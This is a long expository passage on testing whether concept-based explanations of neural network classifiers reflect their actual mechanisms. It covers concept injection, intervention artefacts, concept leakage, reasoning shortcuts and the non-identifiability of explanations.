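The justification for TypeB(i1) consists of two concept facts, LongTrain(i1) and FreightTrain(i1), and two axioms. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ran their injections on network A, but network B could be tested in the same way. Each line of the justification gives a falsifiable prediction.

First, the experimenter needs to know that i1 is not a passenger train, which the justification leaves out. The prediction that removing "long train" will turn the output to no depends on this fact, because a passenger train would still be of type B. A minimal justification lists facts that are enough for the conclusion, but what would happen without one of them depends on all the other ways of reaching that conclusion. In the table, "drawings like i1" are therefore long freight trains that are not passenger trains.

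| Line | Prediction for network B | Control | Failing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongTrain(i1) | Removing "long train" from drawings like i1 turns the output to no. | Removing it from passenger trains leaves the output at yes. | The output stays at yes for drawings like i1, or turns to no for passenger trains too. |
| FreightTrain(i1) | Removing "freight train" from drawings like i1 turns the output to no. | Changing equally many other units in the same layers by similar amounts leaves it at yes. | The output stays at yes, or the arbitrary changes turn it to no just as often. |
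| LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain | In trains that are neither long nor freight nor passenger trains, adding both concepts turns the output to yes. | Adding only one of them leaves it at no. | One concept is enough, or both together are not. |
| TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain | In drawings like i1, removing "long freight train" turns the output to no, and then adding "passenger train" turns it back to yes. | Adding "passenger train" without removing anything leaves it at yes. | The output is yes with neither concept, or no with "passenger train" alone. |

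A network could pass all four tests without forming the intermediate concept of a long freight train. To check for this, an experimenter can hold the units for "long freight train" at their "present" values and remove "long train". If length affects the output only through the intermediate concept, the output will stay at yes. If the output changes to no, length also affects it in another way. The axioms would then correctly predict the results of the simpler changes but misdescribe the steps in between.

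A failed prediction may also mean that the injection failed, so the experimenter should check that the concept has changed, using a mapping network that takes none of the altered units as input. The experimenter should also fix the thresholds and the pass mark in advance.

The four-wagon train i2 has one justification from passengers and one from freight. Probing left open which of these routes network B used, but removing concepts from the network can settle the question. If removing "passenger train" alone changes the output to no, the argument from freight is still valid for i2 but does not describe what network B did. If only removing both concepts changes the output, each route is sufficient for the network, and either justification alone describes only half of the mechanism.

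### Editing the picture instead

A researcher who has no access to a network's activations can still change the image. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) automates this for photographs. A language model that accepts images lists the concepts in a picture, a second program marks each concept's region, and a third erases the region and fills the gap with plausible background. The concept's contribution is f(x) − f(x̃), where x is the original image, x̃ is the edited one, and f is the network's confidence in the class it originally predicted.

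When Russo and colleagues erased a concept from the classifier ResNet50, its confidence fell by 47% on average across 15,380 images, and by 94% when the concept was the most influential one in the image. Classifiers that match images with text were similarly sensitive. Erasing one of the three most influential concepts in one such classifier reduced its accuracy from 69% to 23%, and erasing all three reduced it to 7%.

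OCCAM builds its ontology from the measured effects, whereas the usual approach starts with an ontology written for the task. Russo and colleagues store the effects in a graph that links images, concepts and classes, and use that graph as the ontology. A statement that a concept matters for a class therefore summarises experiments on the network. A reasoner can check whether the entries are consistent with one another, but the evidence for each entry comes from the edits.

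The edits do not always identify which concept the classifier uses, though. In an example for the class "macaw", the concepts with the largest effects included "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage", while "beak" and "eye" had little effect. All five names apply to more or less the whole bird, so erasing any of them erases the bird, and almost any classifier would then lose confidence, whatever concepts it used. A language model's summary of the results presented these effects as evidence that the classifier relies on high-level categories, but they do not establish this.

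Russo and colleagues argue that the drops are not a side effect of the editing. They cite the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of the difference between two collections of images, which was close to zero between the originals and the edited versions (0.76 in one dataset and 1.20 in the other). This is reassuring about the collection as a whole, but a particular image could still contain a misleading smudge. Erasing an equally large region unrelated to the concept would be a more direct control.

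De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite prefer injection for a different reason. A network may not detect the change in an edited picture. If someone draws a passenger car into an image and the output does not change, either the network does not use passenger cars or it failed to detect this one. Injection avoids this ambiguity because it does not depend on detection. However, an edited picture passes through the whole network in the normal way, whereas injection can put the network into a state that no picture would produce.

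### Activations that no picture produces

Injecting "empty train" while the network processes a picture of a train with passengers fixes 14 units at values typical of empty trains, but the other units still respond to the circles in the wagons. No drawing would produce this combination. The most informative tests all create a similar conflict, because they inject a concept that the picture contradicts. Interchange interventions avoid part of this problem because they copy values that do occur for some input, but those values may still not fit with the values around them. The equality circuit is a special case in which every swap produces the state of a real input.

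*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily such states arise. Suppose the natural activation patterns of two units fill a disc with centre c and radius r. The patterns c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r) are both on the edge of the disc. Combining the first unit's value from the first pattern with the second unit's value from the second gives c + (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. With enough swaps, nearly every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes will produce points outside itself. Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in three common intervention methods, all of which moved activations away from their natural distribution.

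Such a shift does not always change the output, but it can still affect the interpretation. The second layer of the equality circuit uses only the sum of h₁ and h₂, so (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same output, although no input produces (0.5, 0.5). The alignment translates two equal activations as an equal pair, but the network treats (0.5, 0.5) as an unequal pair. For this reason, *Causal Abstraction* leaves the translation undefined for values that no input produces.

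Grant and colleagues are more worried about interventions that open a hidden pathway. Here is a minimal invented case. Units u and v are both 1 if a train has a freight wagon and both 0 if it does not. The score for type B is

t + ReLU(u − v),

where t depends only on the background of the drawing. For every real drawing u equals v, so the second term is 0 and freight plays no part in the output. An experimenter who has found u but missed v now injects "has a freight wagon" by setting u to 1. In a drawing without freight, v remains at 0, the score rises by 1, and the output turns to yes. The intervention has confirmed the justification by means of a pathway that the network never uses. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite try to find all the units that are sensitive to a concept, which gives some protection, since changing u and v together would have left the score as it was.

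It is hard to tell in practice which kind of shift has occurred. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) observes that for a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason. Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the search for an alignment to keep the altered activations close to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion weights, the penalty reduced the shift without making the interventions less accurate. They present it as only a first step, because it makes all shifts smaller without identifying the harmful ones.

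The trains allow a more direct check because a program draws them. An experimenter could redraw i1 as a short train with two freight wagons, use a mapping network to confirm that network B detects the change, and record the activations in the later layers. Injecting "not a long train" while network B processes the original drawing should produce similar activations in those layers and the same output. If injection changes the output to "no" and redrawing does not, the injected values have probably activated a pathway that ordinary drawings do not.

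## Evidence from networks built around concepts or rules

The networks in the previous sections were trained only to give the right output, and researchers then looked for concepts inside them. An engineer can also design a network to compute its output only from named concepts. If the last step receives only "long train: yes, freight train: yes, passenger train: no", a justification with those premises refers to values that the network used.

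### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

Koh and colleagues introduced the best-known design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. As Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe it, one layer has a single unit for each concept, and the rest of the network computes the output from that layer. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write such a model as

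f(x) = g(h(x)), with h(x) in [0, 1]ᵏ,

where h turns the image x into k concept scores and g turns the scores into an output. People supply labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer, and training uses both.

This design guarantees that two images with the same k scores get the same output. A type B network built this way could respond to the background of a drawing only if the background changed a concept score. Testing a concept is also easier than in an ordinary network, because the experimenter can overwrite one score instead of searching two million units for the right ones. The guarantee doesn't cover h, which may still recognise freight wagons by some shortcut.

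It also leaves open how much a score can carry. Suppose a bottleneck has only one concept, "freight train", and g outputs yes if its score is above 0.8:

| Drawing | Score for "freight train" | Concept reading (threshold 0.5) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long freight train | 0.9 | present | yes |
| Short freight train | 0.7 | present | no |
| Train without freight | 0.1 | absent | no |

In this invented example, every concept reading is correct and the output depends only on the score. But the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 encodes length, a concept missing from the explanation. Researchers call this concept leakage. A simple check is to set a concept to the value it supposedly already has. Changing the short freight train's score from 0.7 to 1 should make no difference, since the concept was already present, but here it changes the output to yes.

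Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach g would stop this leak, but the network could then no longer separate the first two rows. Many designs do the opposite and let each concept carry more information. In a concept embedding model, g receives a list of numbers for each concept, and Kůr and colleagues note that such lists "can retain predictive information beyond their scalar concept activations".

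### Formulas and exact sums

A logic-explained network is a concept-based classifier designed so that one can extract a logical formula from it. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, do this with a layer that makes the concepts compete. For each class, the relevance γⱼ of concept j is the sum of the absolute weights that lead out of it. The layer multiplies the concept's score by

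exp((γⱼ − γₘₐₓ) / τ),

where γₘₐₓ is the largest relevance and τ a setting that controls how sharp the competition is. The most relevant concept therefore keeps its full score, and training adds a penalty for spreading relevance over many concepts. To obtain the formula, the program keeps the concepts whose factor is at least 0.5, rounds their scores, and lists the combinations for which the network outputs yes. It joins the concepts within a combination by "and" and the combinations by "or".

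Such a formula is closer to the mechanism than a theory fitted to outputs alone, because the network computes with the same concepts, but it is still an approximation. Take three concepts with relevances 3, 1 and 0.5, and let τ be 1. Their factors are 1, 0.14 and 0.08, so the formula includes only the first. The network still receives 14% of the second score and 8% of the third, which could decide the output in a close case. Rounding also loses information. Barbiero and colleagues point out that the scores (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (0, 1), so the formula can't express any difference in how the network treats them.

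Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, obtain an exact account by changing the arithmetic of the units. A unit in their network has weights w of total length 1, adds no constant, and produces

(w·x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1),

where the cosine measures how well the input x lines up with the weights and B is a setting. With w = (0.6, 0.8), x = (4, 3) and B = 2, the weighted sum is 4.8, the cosine is 0.96 and the output is 4.608. If one counts the cosine as part of the weights, the output is a sum of two contributions of 2.304 each. Layers of such units again give a sum of this kind. In the middle, a sparse autoencoder replaces a layer's activations with a combination of learned features, and the later layers receive only this combination. The score for a class then equals the sum of the features' contributions, and each feature's activation equals the sum of contributions from the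 pixels. In one photograph, a feature for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

Even when contributions add up exactly to the output, an input's contribution may differ from the effect of removing it. If the second input in the example drops from 3 to 0, the cosine falls to 0.6 and the output falls by 3.168 to 1.44. That input had contributed only 2.304, but removing it also changed the weight on the other input. Kůr and colleagues prove that a concept's contribution equals the effect of removing it when the part of the network after the concepts is a weighted sum plus a constant. They also bound the difference for some other networks. A justification that is supposed to predict what would happen without a freight wagon needs to give the effect of removing it.

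The features in FaCT also have no names. The network learns them during training, and a person then looks at the highlighted pixels and decides that one of them means "yellow". Someone would have to confirm that the name is right before an ontology could use the feature as a premise, and names are a problem even in networks that have them from the start.

### Correct sums from swapped digits

Labelling every concept in every training image is expensive. Many designs therefore supply the network with the rules and train it only on final answers, hoping that the concepts will take on their intended meaning because the rules need them. DeepProbLog, a widely used system of this kind, computes the probability of an answer y as

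p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over all concept combinations c that give y under the rules.

For two handwritten digits that add up to 3, the probability assigned to the correct sum is p(0, 3) + p(1, 2) + p(2, 1) + p(3, 0). Training raises this total, and it can do so by increasing any of the four terms.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an example small enough to work through. A network sees handwritten digits from 0 to 3 and has to give each a different value. It learns from two facts: the written 0 and the written 3 add up to 3, and so do the written 1 and the written 2. The first pair can be {0, 3} or {1, 2}, the second pair takes whatever is left, and each pair can go either way round. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings:

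| Reading | Written 0 | Written 1 | Written 2 | Written 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intended) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All eight readings give the right sums and obey the rules of arithmetic. Seven of them are reasoning shortcuts, which *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines as concept predictions that fit the training labels as well as possible without matching the true concepts. A network that has learned the second reading and sees a written 1 next to a written 2 would justify its answer with "the first digit is 2, the second is 1, and 2 + 1 = 3". This justification misdescribes the picture but accurately describes the last part of the computation, since those values did produce the output.

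If the network also has to get 0 + 1 = 1 right, only readings 1 and 3 remain possible, and adding 0 + 2 = 2 rules out reading 3. Alternatively, labeling the written 1 as 1 leaves two readings, and labeling the written 0 as well leaves only one.

If the rules assign the same answer to different combinations of concepts, a network can fit the answers perfectly and still have the wrong concepts, even with unlimited data of the same kind. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* and give the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the training images include all four combinations of the two, the network has to read an image with neither as "neither", since any other reading would stop the car. But it can read each of the other three combinations as any of the three that mean "stop", so 3³ =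 27 readings produce perfect driving, and 26 of them are wrong.

A self-driving car whose network mistakes pedestrians for red lights would still stop for a pedestrian, but its stated reason would be a red light. The same mistake would be dangerous in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would not stop for the pedestrian.

Overwriting the "red light" unit would not expose the confusion, because the output follows the rule whatever the unit responds to. An interchange intervention could, if someone knows what both pictures show. Suppose the "red light" unit responds to pedestrians and the "pedestrian" unit responds to red lights. The base picture shows only a red light, and the source picture shows neither. If the units were labeled correctly, copying the "red light" unit's value from the source would let the car go. Here the car still stops, because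 the "pedestrian" unit is responding to the light.

### How often it happens

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, assembled tasks with known concepts so that one can score concepts and answers separately. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, added further experiments. These are DeepProbLog's average scores when it has the correct rules. The measure is F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier:

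| Task | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Sum of two digits, trained on a few even-only or odd-only pairs | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Whether the sum of two digits is odd | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Driving decisions in computer-generated street scenes | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The first two rows use the same rule of addition and differ only in their training pairs. In the second row, the network got nearly all the sums right but nearly all the digits wrong. When the task is to tell whether a sum is odd or even, an especially simple shortcut is to read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1.

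In the 2024 tests, a little concept supervision was not enough for a model to recognise digits accurately. A concept bottleneck model trained with 100 labelled examples, covering only four of the ten digits, scored 0.89 on the sums in the second row but 0.44 on the digits. In the street scenes, DeepProbLog's score for driving decisions fell from 0.80 to 0.62 under the ambulance rules.

Concept bottleneck models usually learn the rule as well, which creates more ways to go wrong. For odd and even sums of digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the network learns it. They then trained a bottleneck model without any pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one. Such a network can read each digit as 0 or 1 and subtract the second from the first, which works for every training pair and fails for the missing ones. They varied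 whether the network received labels for the concepts and direct training on the rule, in the form of true concepts paired with answers:

| Concept labels | Training on the rule | F1, familiar kinds of pair | F1, even digit before odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| full | none | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| full | full | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The third row shows that labelling the concepts is not always enough. The network had labels for all the digits but still learned a rule that failed on the new pairs.

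### When the concepts have only one possible meaning

In the same study, Bortolotti and colleagues prove that the concepts are identifiable under one condition, meaning that any network that fits the answers perfectly has the intended concepts and the intended rule. The condition concerns pairs of mappings, where the first assigns a fixed concept reading to each true combination of concepts and the second is a fixed rule from readings to answers. The only pairs that fit the training data must be the intended one and harmless relabellings of it. The proof assumes that the image determines the true concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the network can't improve its predictions by splitting probability between two readings. Ordinary digit addition meets the condition, which agrees with the first row of the benchmark results.

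Whether a task meets this condition depends on details that are hard to judge by eye. The 2024 benchmark includes a program that counts the readings compatible with a task. For the rule "all three bits are 1", with every combination in the training data, the program finds six readings, one for each order in which the bits can be named. For "an odd number of bits are 1", it finds 24, because inverting any two bits also leaves the answer unchanged. With a single training example, the count for this second rule rises to 192.

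Takemura and colleagues ran a similar search on eight benchmark tasks, requiring the network to use each concept exactly once. Two tasks had no shortcuts and two had one each. Two others, about patterns of coloured shapes and about objects in a scene, had 3,455 and 5,759, and both driving tasks exceeded the search limit of 10,000. The counts for these last four tasks are upper bounds, because the search used only a handful of invented examples per task and a full training set would rule out some of the shortcuts. Finding one shortcut is enough to show that a task is ambiguous, but proving that none exists is coNP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every task. The searches here took about half a second at most.

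Their program can also repair a task by fixing the meaning of one concept at a time until no shortcut remains. For one of the driving tasks, it had to fix all 21 concepts because the rules did so little to determine what they meant.

Specifying the intended concepts may take only a few labels, though. Shortcuts arise because the network is trained only on the answers, which Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, describe as a proxy for the true concepts. A shortcut fits the answers perfectly, leaving no error for ordinary training to correct. But according to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), one labelled image per digit can rule out the shortcut, because only the intended reading matches all the examples. Handwritten digits are a favourable case because most 3s look alike. Obstacles on a road vary more, so a photograph of one is a much poorer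 guide to what the next will look like.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite avoid most of this trouble because they train each mapping network on labelled examples of its concept. Their concept names therefore match the drawings well, but the concepts are not guaranteed to be connected to the output. A network built around rules and trained on answers has that connection, but its concept names may not match the drawings. Building the concepts into the network and labelling them addresses both problems, though leakage is still possible. However, this produces a new network, which would not explain how the original network B classifies trains.

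### Networks whose mechanism is known in advance

Researchers have no known mechanism against which to check an explanation of an ordinary trained network, but they can build a network whose mechanism they specify themselves. Tracr, a compiler DeepMind released in 2023, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. One such program computes, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of symbols so far that are x. For the sequence x, a, x, x, it outputs 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. One component of the compiled network marks which symbols are x and another averages the marks, so the engineer knows in advance what each part does.

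Knowing which components the program uses makes it possible to grade an explanation method like a medical test. If the program uses four components and the method names five, three of them correctly, it has found 75% of the mechanism, and 40% of what it reported is wrong. The same comparison can reveal when a method gives a neat explanation of a component that has no effect.

Compiled weights are unusually clean. Tracr gives each variable its own place in the network, whereas trained networks often use one unit for several concepts or keep several copies of the same information. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers released in 2024, is meant to be more realistic. Its networks were trained with an objective that rewarded them for responding to interchange interventions as a chosen program would, and for making everything outside the planned circuit irrelevant to the output. Their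 weights therefore look more like those of an ordinary network. However, using them to test a method based on interchange interventions is partly circular, since such a method is likely to do well on networks that were trained to respond correctly to those interventions.

If a method fails to recover a planted mechanism, there is little reason to trust its account of an unknown one. Success is weaker evidence about other networks, because it shows only that the method can recover a mechanism of that kind and size, and an ordinary network may contain backup routes or no short program at all. Planting the mechanism in a network that otherwise resembles the one of interest narrows this gap. The skin-cancer network trained without the microscope frame is a modest example. Linear probes assigned importance to the frame, and the researchers could recognise this as an error only because they had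 controlled the training images.

The traffic-signal experiment could also be set up with a known correct answer. Researchers could label the drawings by the top signals alone, switch the bottom signals on and off at random, and train the networks on these drawings. An accurate network would have to use the top signals. The researchers could then induce a theory for it from the original drawings. Since DL-Learner's theories include the bottom signals by default, a theory that included the top ones instead would be a success for the method.

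## How many accounts fit one network, and what could make one of them true

The four-wagon train i2 has two valid justifications, and a theory about wagons can predict a network's outputs nearly as well as a theory about whole trains. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite do not regard this as a problem. They compare a justification to a description in coordinates. Someone may understand a geometric phenomenon before learning any coordinate system and later describe it in Cartesian or polar coordinates. The two descriptions will differ, and probably neither will literally match the person's inner understanding, but both are "meaningful and plausible, which is often enough".

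### Different descriptions and conflicting ones

Cartesian coordinates locate a point by its distance to the right and its distance up, while polar coordinates use its distance from the origin and an angle. The point (3, 4) is at distance 5 and an angle of about 53°. Each pair of numbers determines the other, so two people can use different systems without disagreeing about where the point is.

One coordinate system can still match a mechanism better than another. A tower crane turns its arm and runs a trolley along it, so its motors control an angle and a distance. A gantry crane moves along two sets of rails at right angles. Polar and Cartesian coordinates both correctly describe the position of either crane's load. But if the motor that turns the tower crane's arm jams, polar coordinates give the simpler account of where the load can still go, because the angle stays the same and the distance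 can change.

Descriptions at different levels of detail can also be true together. Two descriptions conflict only if they make different causal claims at the same level. The two justifications for i2 do not conflict as arguments, since the train carries both passengers and freight, but they do conflict when people read them as accounts of the mechanism. If one person claims that network B would have output no without the passengers, and another claims that it would still have output yes, at most one of them is right. The comparison with coordinates doesn't cover this case, because an argument based on passengers can't be converted into one based on freight.

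Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call two explanations of a network incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but attribute different algorithms to it or place the same algorithm in different parts of it. They then looked for incompatible explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

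Their main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one input is 1. They removed units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 remaining circuits that still computed XOR by themselves. For each circuit, they searched for ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, so that the gates fitted the activations from layer to layer. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

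A hypothetical network shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Its first layer has two units, a = 2x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ + 2x₂. Later units compute y = a + b − 2 ReLU(a + b − 3). An output of 3 means yes and 0 means no.

| Inputs | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If a unit counts as "on" when it is above 1, then a is on when the first input is 1, b is on when the second input is 1, and the later units compute whether exactly one of a and b is on. If a instead counts as on above 0 and b above 2, then a means "at least one input is 1", b means "both inputs are 1", and the output is yes if a is on and b is off. Swapping these last two thresholds gives a third reading. All three readings fit every ordinary run of the network.

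Interchange interventions are a harder test. Copying a from the run on (0, 1) into the run on (1, 0) makes both units 1, so y is 2. That is closer to yes than to no, but the first reading predicts no because neither unit is above 1. Similar swaps rule out the other two readings.

Méloux and colleagues' second approach used interchange interventions, but it did not produce a unique answer either. They wrote two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of units that could serve as each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm and not counting those contained in a more general one.

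When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits that worked in its last few layers alone.

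These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations really disagree. Two circuits that differ by one superfluous connection count as two explanations. Two locations for the same algorithm may both be right if the network contains two copies of it. XOR also has only four input combinations, which constrain the explanations very little. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. A network trained on 25,000 drawings has to satisfy many more constraints, but it also has many more units in which alternatives could exist. Méloux and colleagues argue that no one should assume the problem disappears in larger networks until someone demonstrates it.

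Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either, because several are often equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether one should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it involves one more unit.

### Dead salmon and redundant routes

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity apparently predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had deliberately left out a standard correction for thousands of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems, and distinguishes four. The last column gives examples of each using the trains and the traffic signals.

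| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample, the random seed or the settings. | Input Reduce finds a different pair of units for EmptyTrain on another run. |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. | No theory over the available concepts can define type A. |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well. | One theory cites the top signals and another the bottom signals. |
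| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The score measures something other than what the researcher claims. | Someone concludes from a successful probe that network B uses freight wagons. |

Ordinary statistics can deal with the first problem. For the last, the paper takes the comparison with untrained copies, already used for probes, and turns it into a statistical test that also applies to other methods. If k of B randomized copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). In one test, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the language model BERT. They did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but no layer gave a statistically significant result when compared with 100 randomized copies.

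Non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if either unit is 1. A candidate explanation lists the units that matter. The usual test sets all other units to 0 and checks whether the output is still right. The last two columns show each candidate's prediction when X is 0 and someone sets one unit to 1.

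| | Output in the usual test | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | same as X | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | same as X | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | same as X | 1 | 1 |
| Neither matters | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *The actual network* | *same as X* | *1* | *1* |

The usual test leaves three candidate explanations. Preferring the smallest leaves two, and nothing could favour one of these over the other, because swapping A and B does not change the network. The extra interventions leave only the correct explanation. Adding tests can never enlarge the set of explanations that pass them all perfectly.

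Train i2 might be such a case if network B has one route for passengers and another for freight. When both routes are known, it is obvious which interventions to try. But in a large network, some redundant routes may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate them.

### A proof that flexible maps can align anything

The map that translates activations into an algorithm's variables can be as simple as a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm that solves a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that satisfies five assumptions:

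- One can list the possible inputs, as one can with images made of finitely many pixels.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task correctly for every input.

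The second assumption can fail because a unit that turns all negative totals into zero may discard information. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random initial weights. They also found no violations in their small trained networks.

To illustrate the idea of the proof with the trains, suppose someone wants to align network B with an algorithm that has a variable for "long train".

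1. Number the drawings. Choose a map that gives each activation pattern new coordinates, each of which identifies the drawing by itself. Drawing 17 becomes (17, 17) and drawing 52 becomes (52, 52).
2. Let the first coordinate stand for "long train". To find the variable's value, look up whether the drawing with that number shows a long train.
3. Swap the first coordinate of drawing 52 into drawing 17. The result, (52, 17), belongs to no drawing, so one is still free to decide which activations the map will assign to it.
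4. Work out what the algorithm would output with the length from drawing 52 and everything else from drawing 17. Assign to (52, 17) some unused activation pattern for which network B gives that output.

There are always enough unused patterns, because the drawings and their combinations can be listed, while the patterns that lead to a given output are too numerous to list. Assigning an unused pattern to every combination in every layer produces perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

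The construction puts the algorithm's answers into the map. The network only has to distinguish the drawings and be able to produce both outputs. The same construction works for any other correct algorithm, however contrived, so a perfect score with such a map is no evidence of how the network classifies trains.

The theorem does not cover networks that fail at the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested some of those. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a non-linear map, they aligned this algorithm perfectly with language models whose weights were still random. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, they reached more than 80% with random networks.

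A map that exists in theory may still be hard to find. One algorithm for the comparison task, which first copies one of the objects, stayed at about 50% with every map the researchers tried. They suspect their non-linear map was not powerful enough.

Concept injection is less prone to this problem than methods that learn a map, because its single tuned threshold cannot store an answer for every combination of drawings. Its results could still be non-identifiable, since the XOR network had 159 perfect alignments without any learned map.

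### Possible mechanisms and actual ones

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, distinguishes how-possibly models, which describe how some set of parts could produce a phenomenon, from how-actually models, which describe the parts and activities that do produce it. The justification for TypeB(i1) is a how-possibly model. A system that detected length and freight and then combined them would classify the drawing correctly, but the derivation provides no evidence that network B works this way. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's own caution about their justifications fits this view.

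If several accounts fit one network, a realist will keep looking for the true one. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that generalises contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations it performs on its learned representations. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match the network's outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its intermediate steps to match the network's activations layer by layer. By the second standard, a reasoner's derivation is not a candidate explanation until someone assigns its steps to parts of the network.

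The XOR results do not refute this position, because a network can have one true mechanism even if the available tests leave thousands of candidates. But a realist who claims to have found the mechanism needs evidence that excludes the other candidates, which is why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls identifiability the empirical precondition for realist claims.

Checking whether the step "long train" matches a layer requires a rule for comparing a statement with thousands of numbers. The alignment theorem shows that if this rule can be arbitrarily complicated, every correct algorithm matches. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard is therefore only as strong as the limits on the rule.

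### True at its own level

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system: the computational level (what it computes and why), the algorithmic level (the representations and steps it uses) and the implementation level (how these are realised physically). For network B, the ontology's definition of type B belongs to the computational level, and the weights and hardware belong to the implementation level. Whether the network works out length and freight separately and then combines them is an algorithmic question.

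This helps explain how a justification can be accurate in one sense and unsupported in another. High fidelity is evidence that the ontology describes what network B computes, but not that it lists the steps the network takes.

Geiger and colleagues argue that abstract descriptions at the algorithmic level can be true. In their view, a system implements an algorithm if we can recover the algorithm's causal structure by dividing the system into suitable variables, grouping them and ignoring some detail. An account in terms of "long train" and "freight train" would then be as true of network B as a list of its activations, and more useful for most purposes. The first step, dividing the system into variables, is a kind of translation, like changing coordinates. But the translated description must also predict the effects of interventions, which de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's comparison with coordinates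 leaves out.

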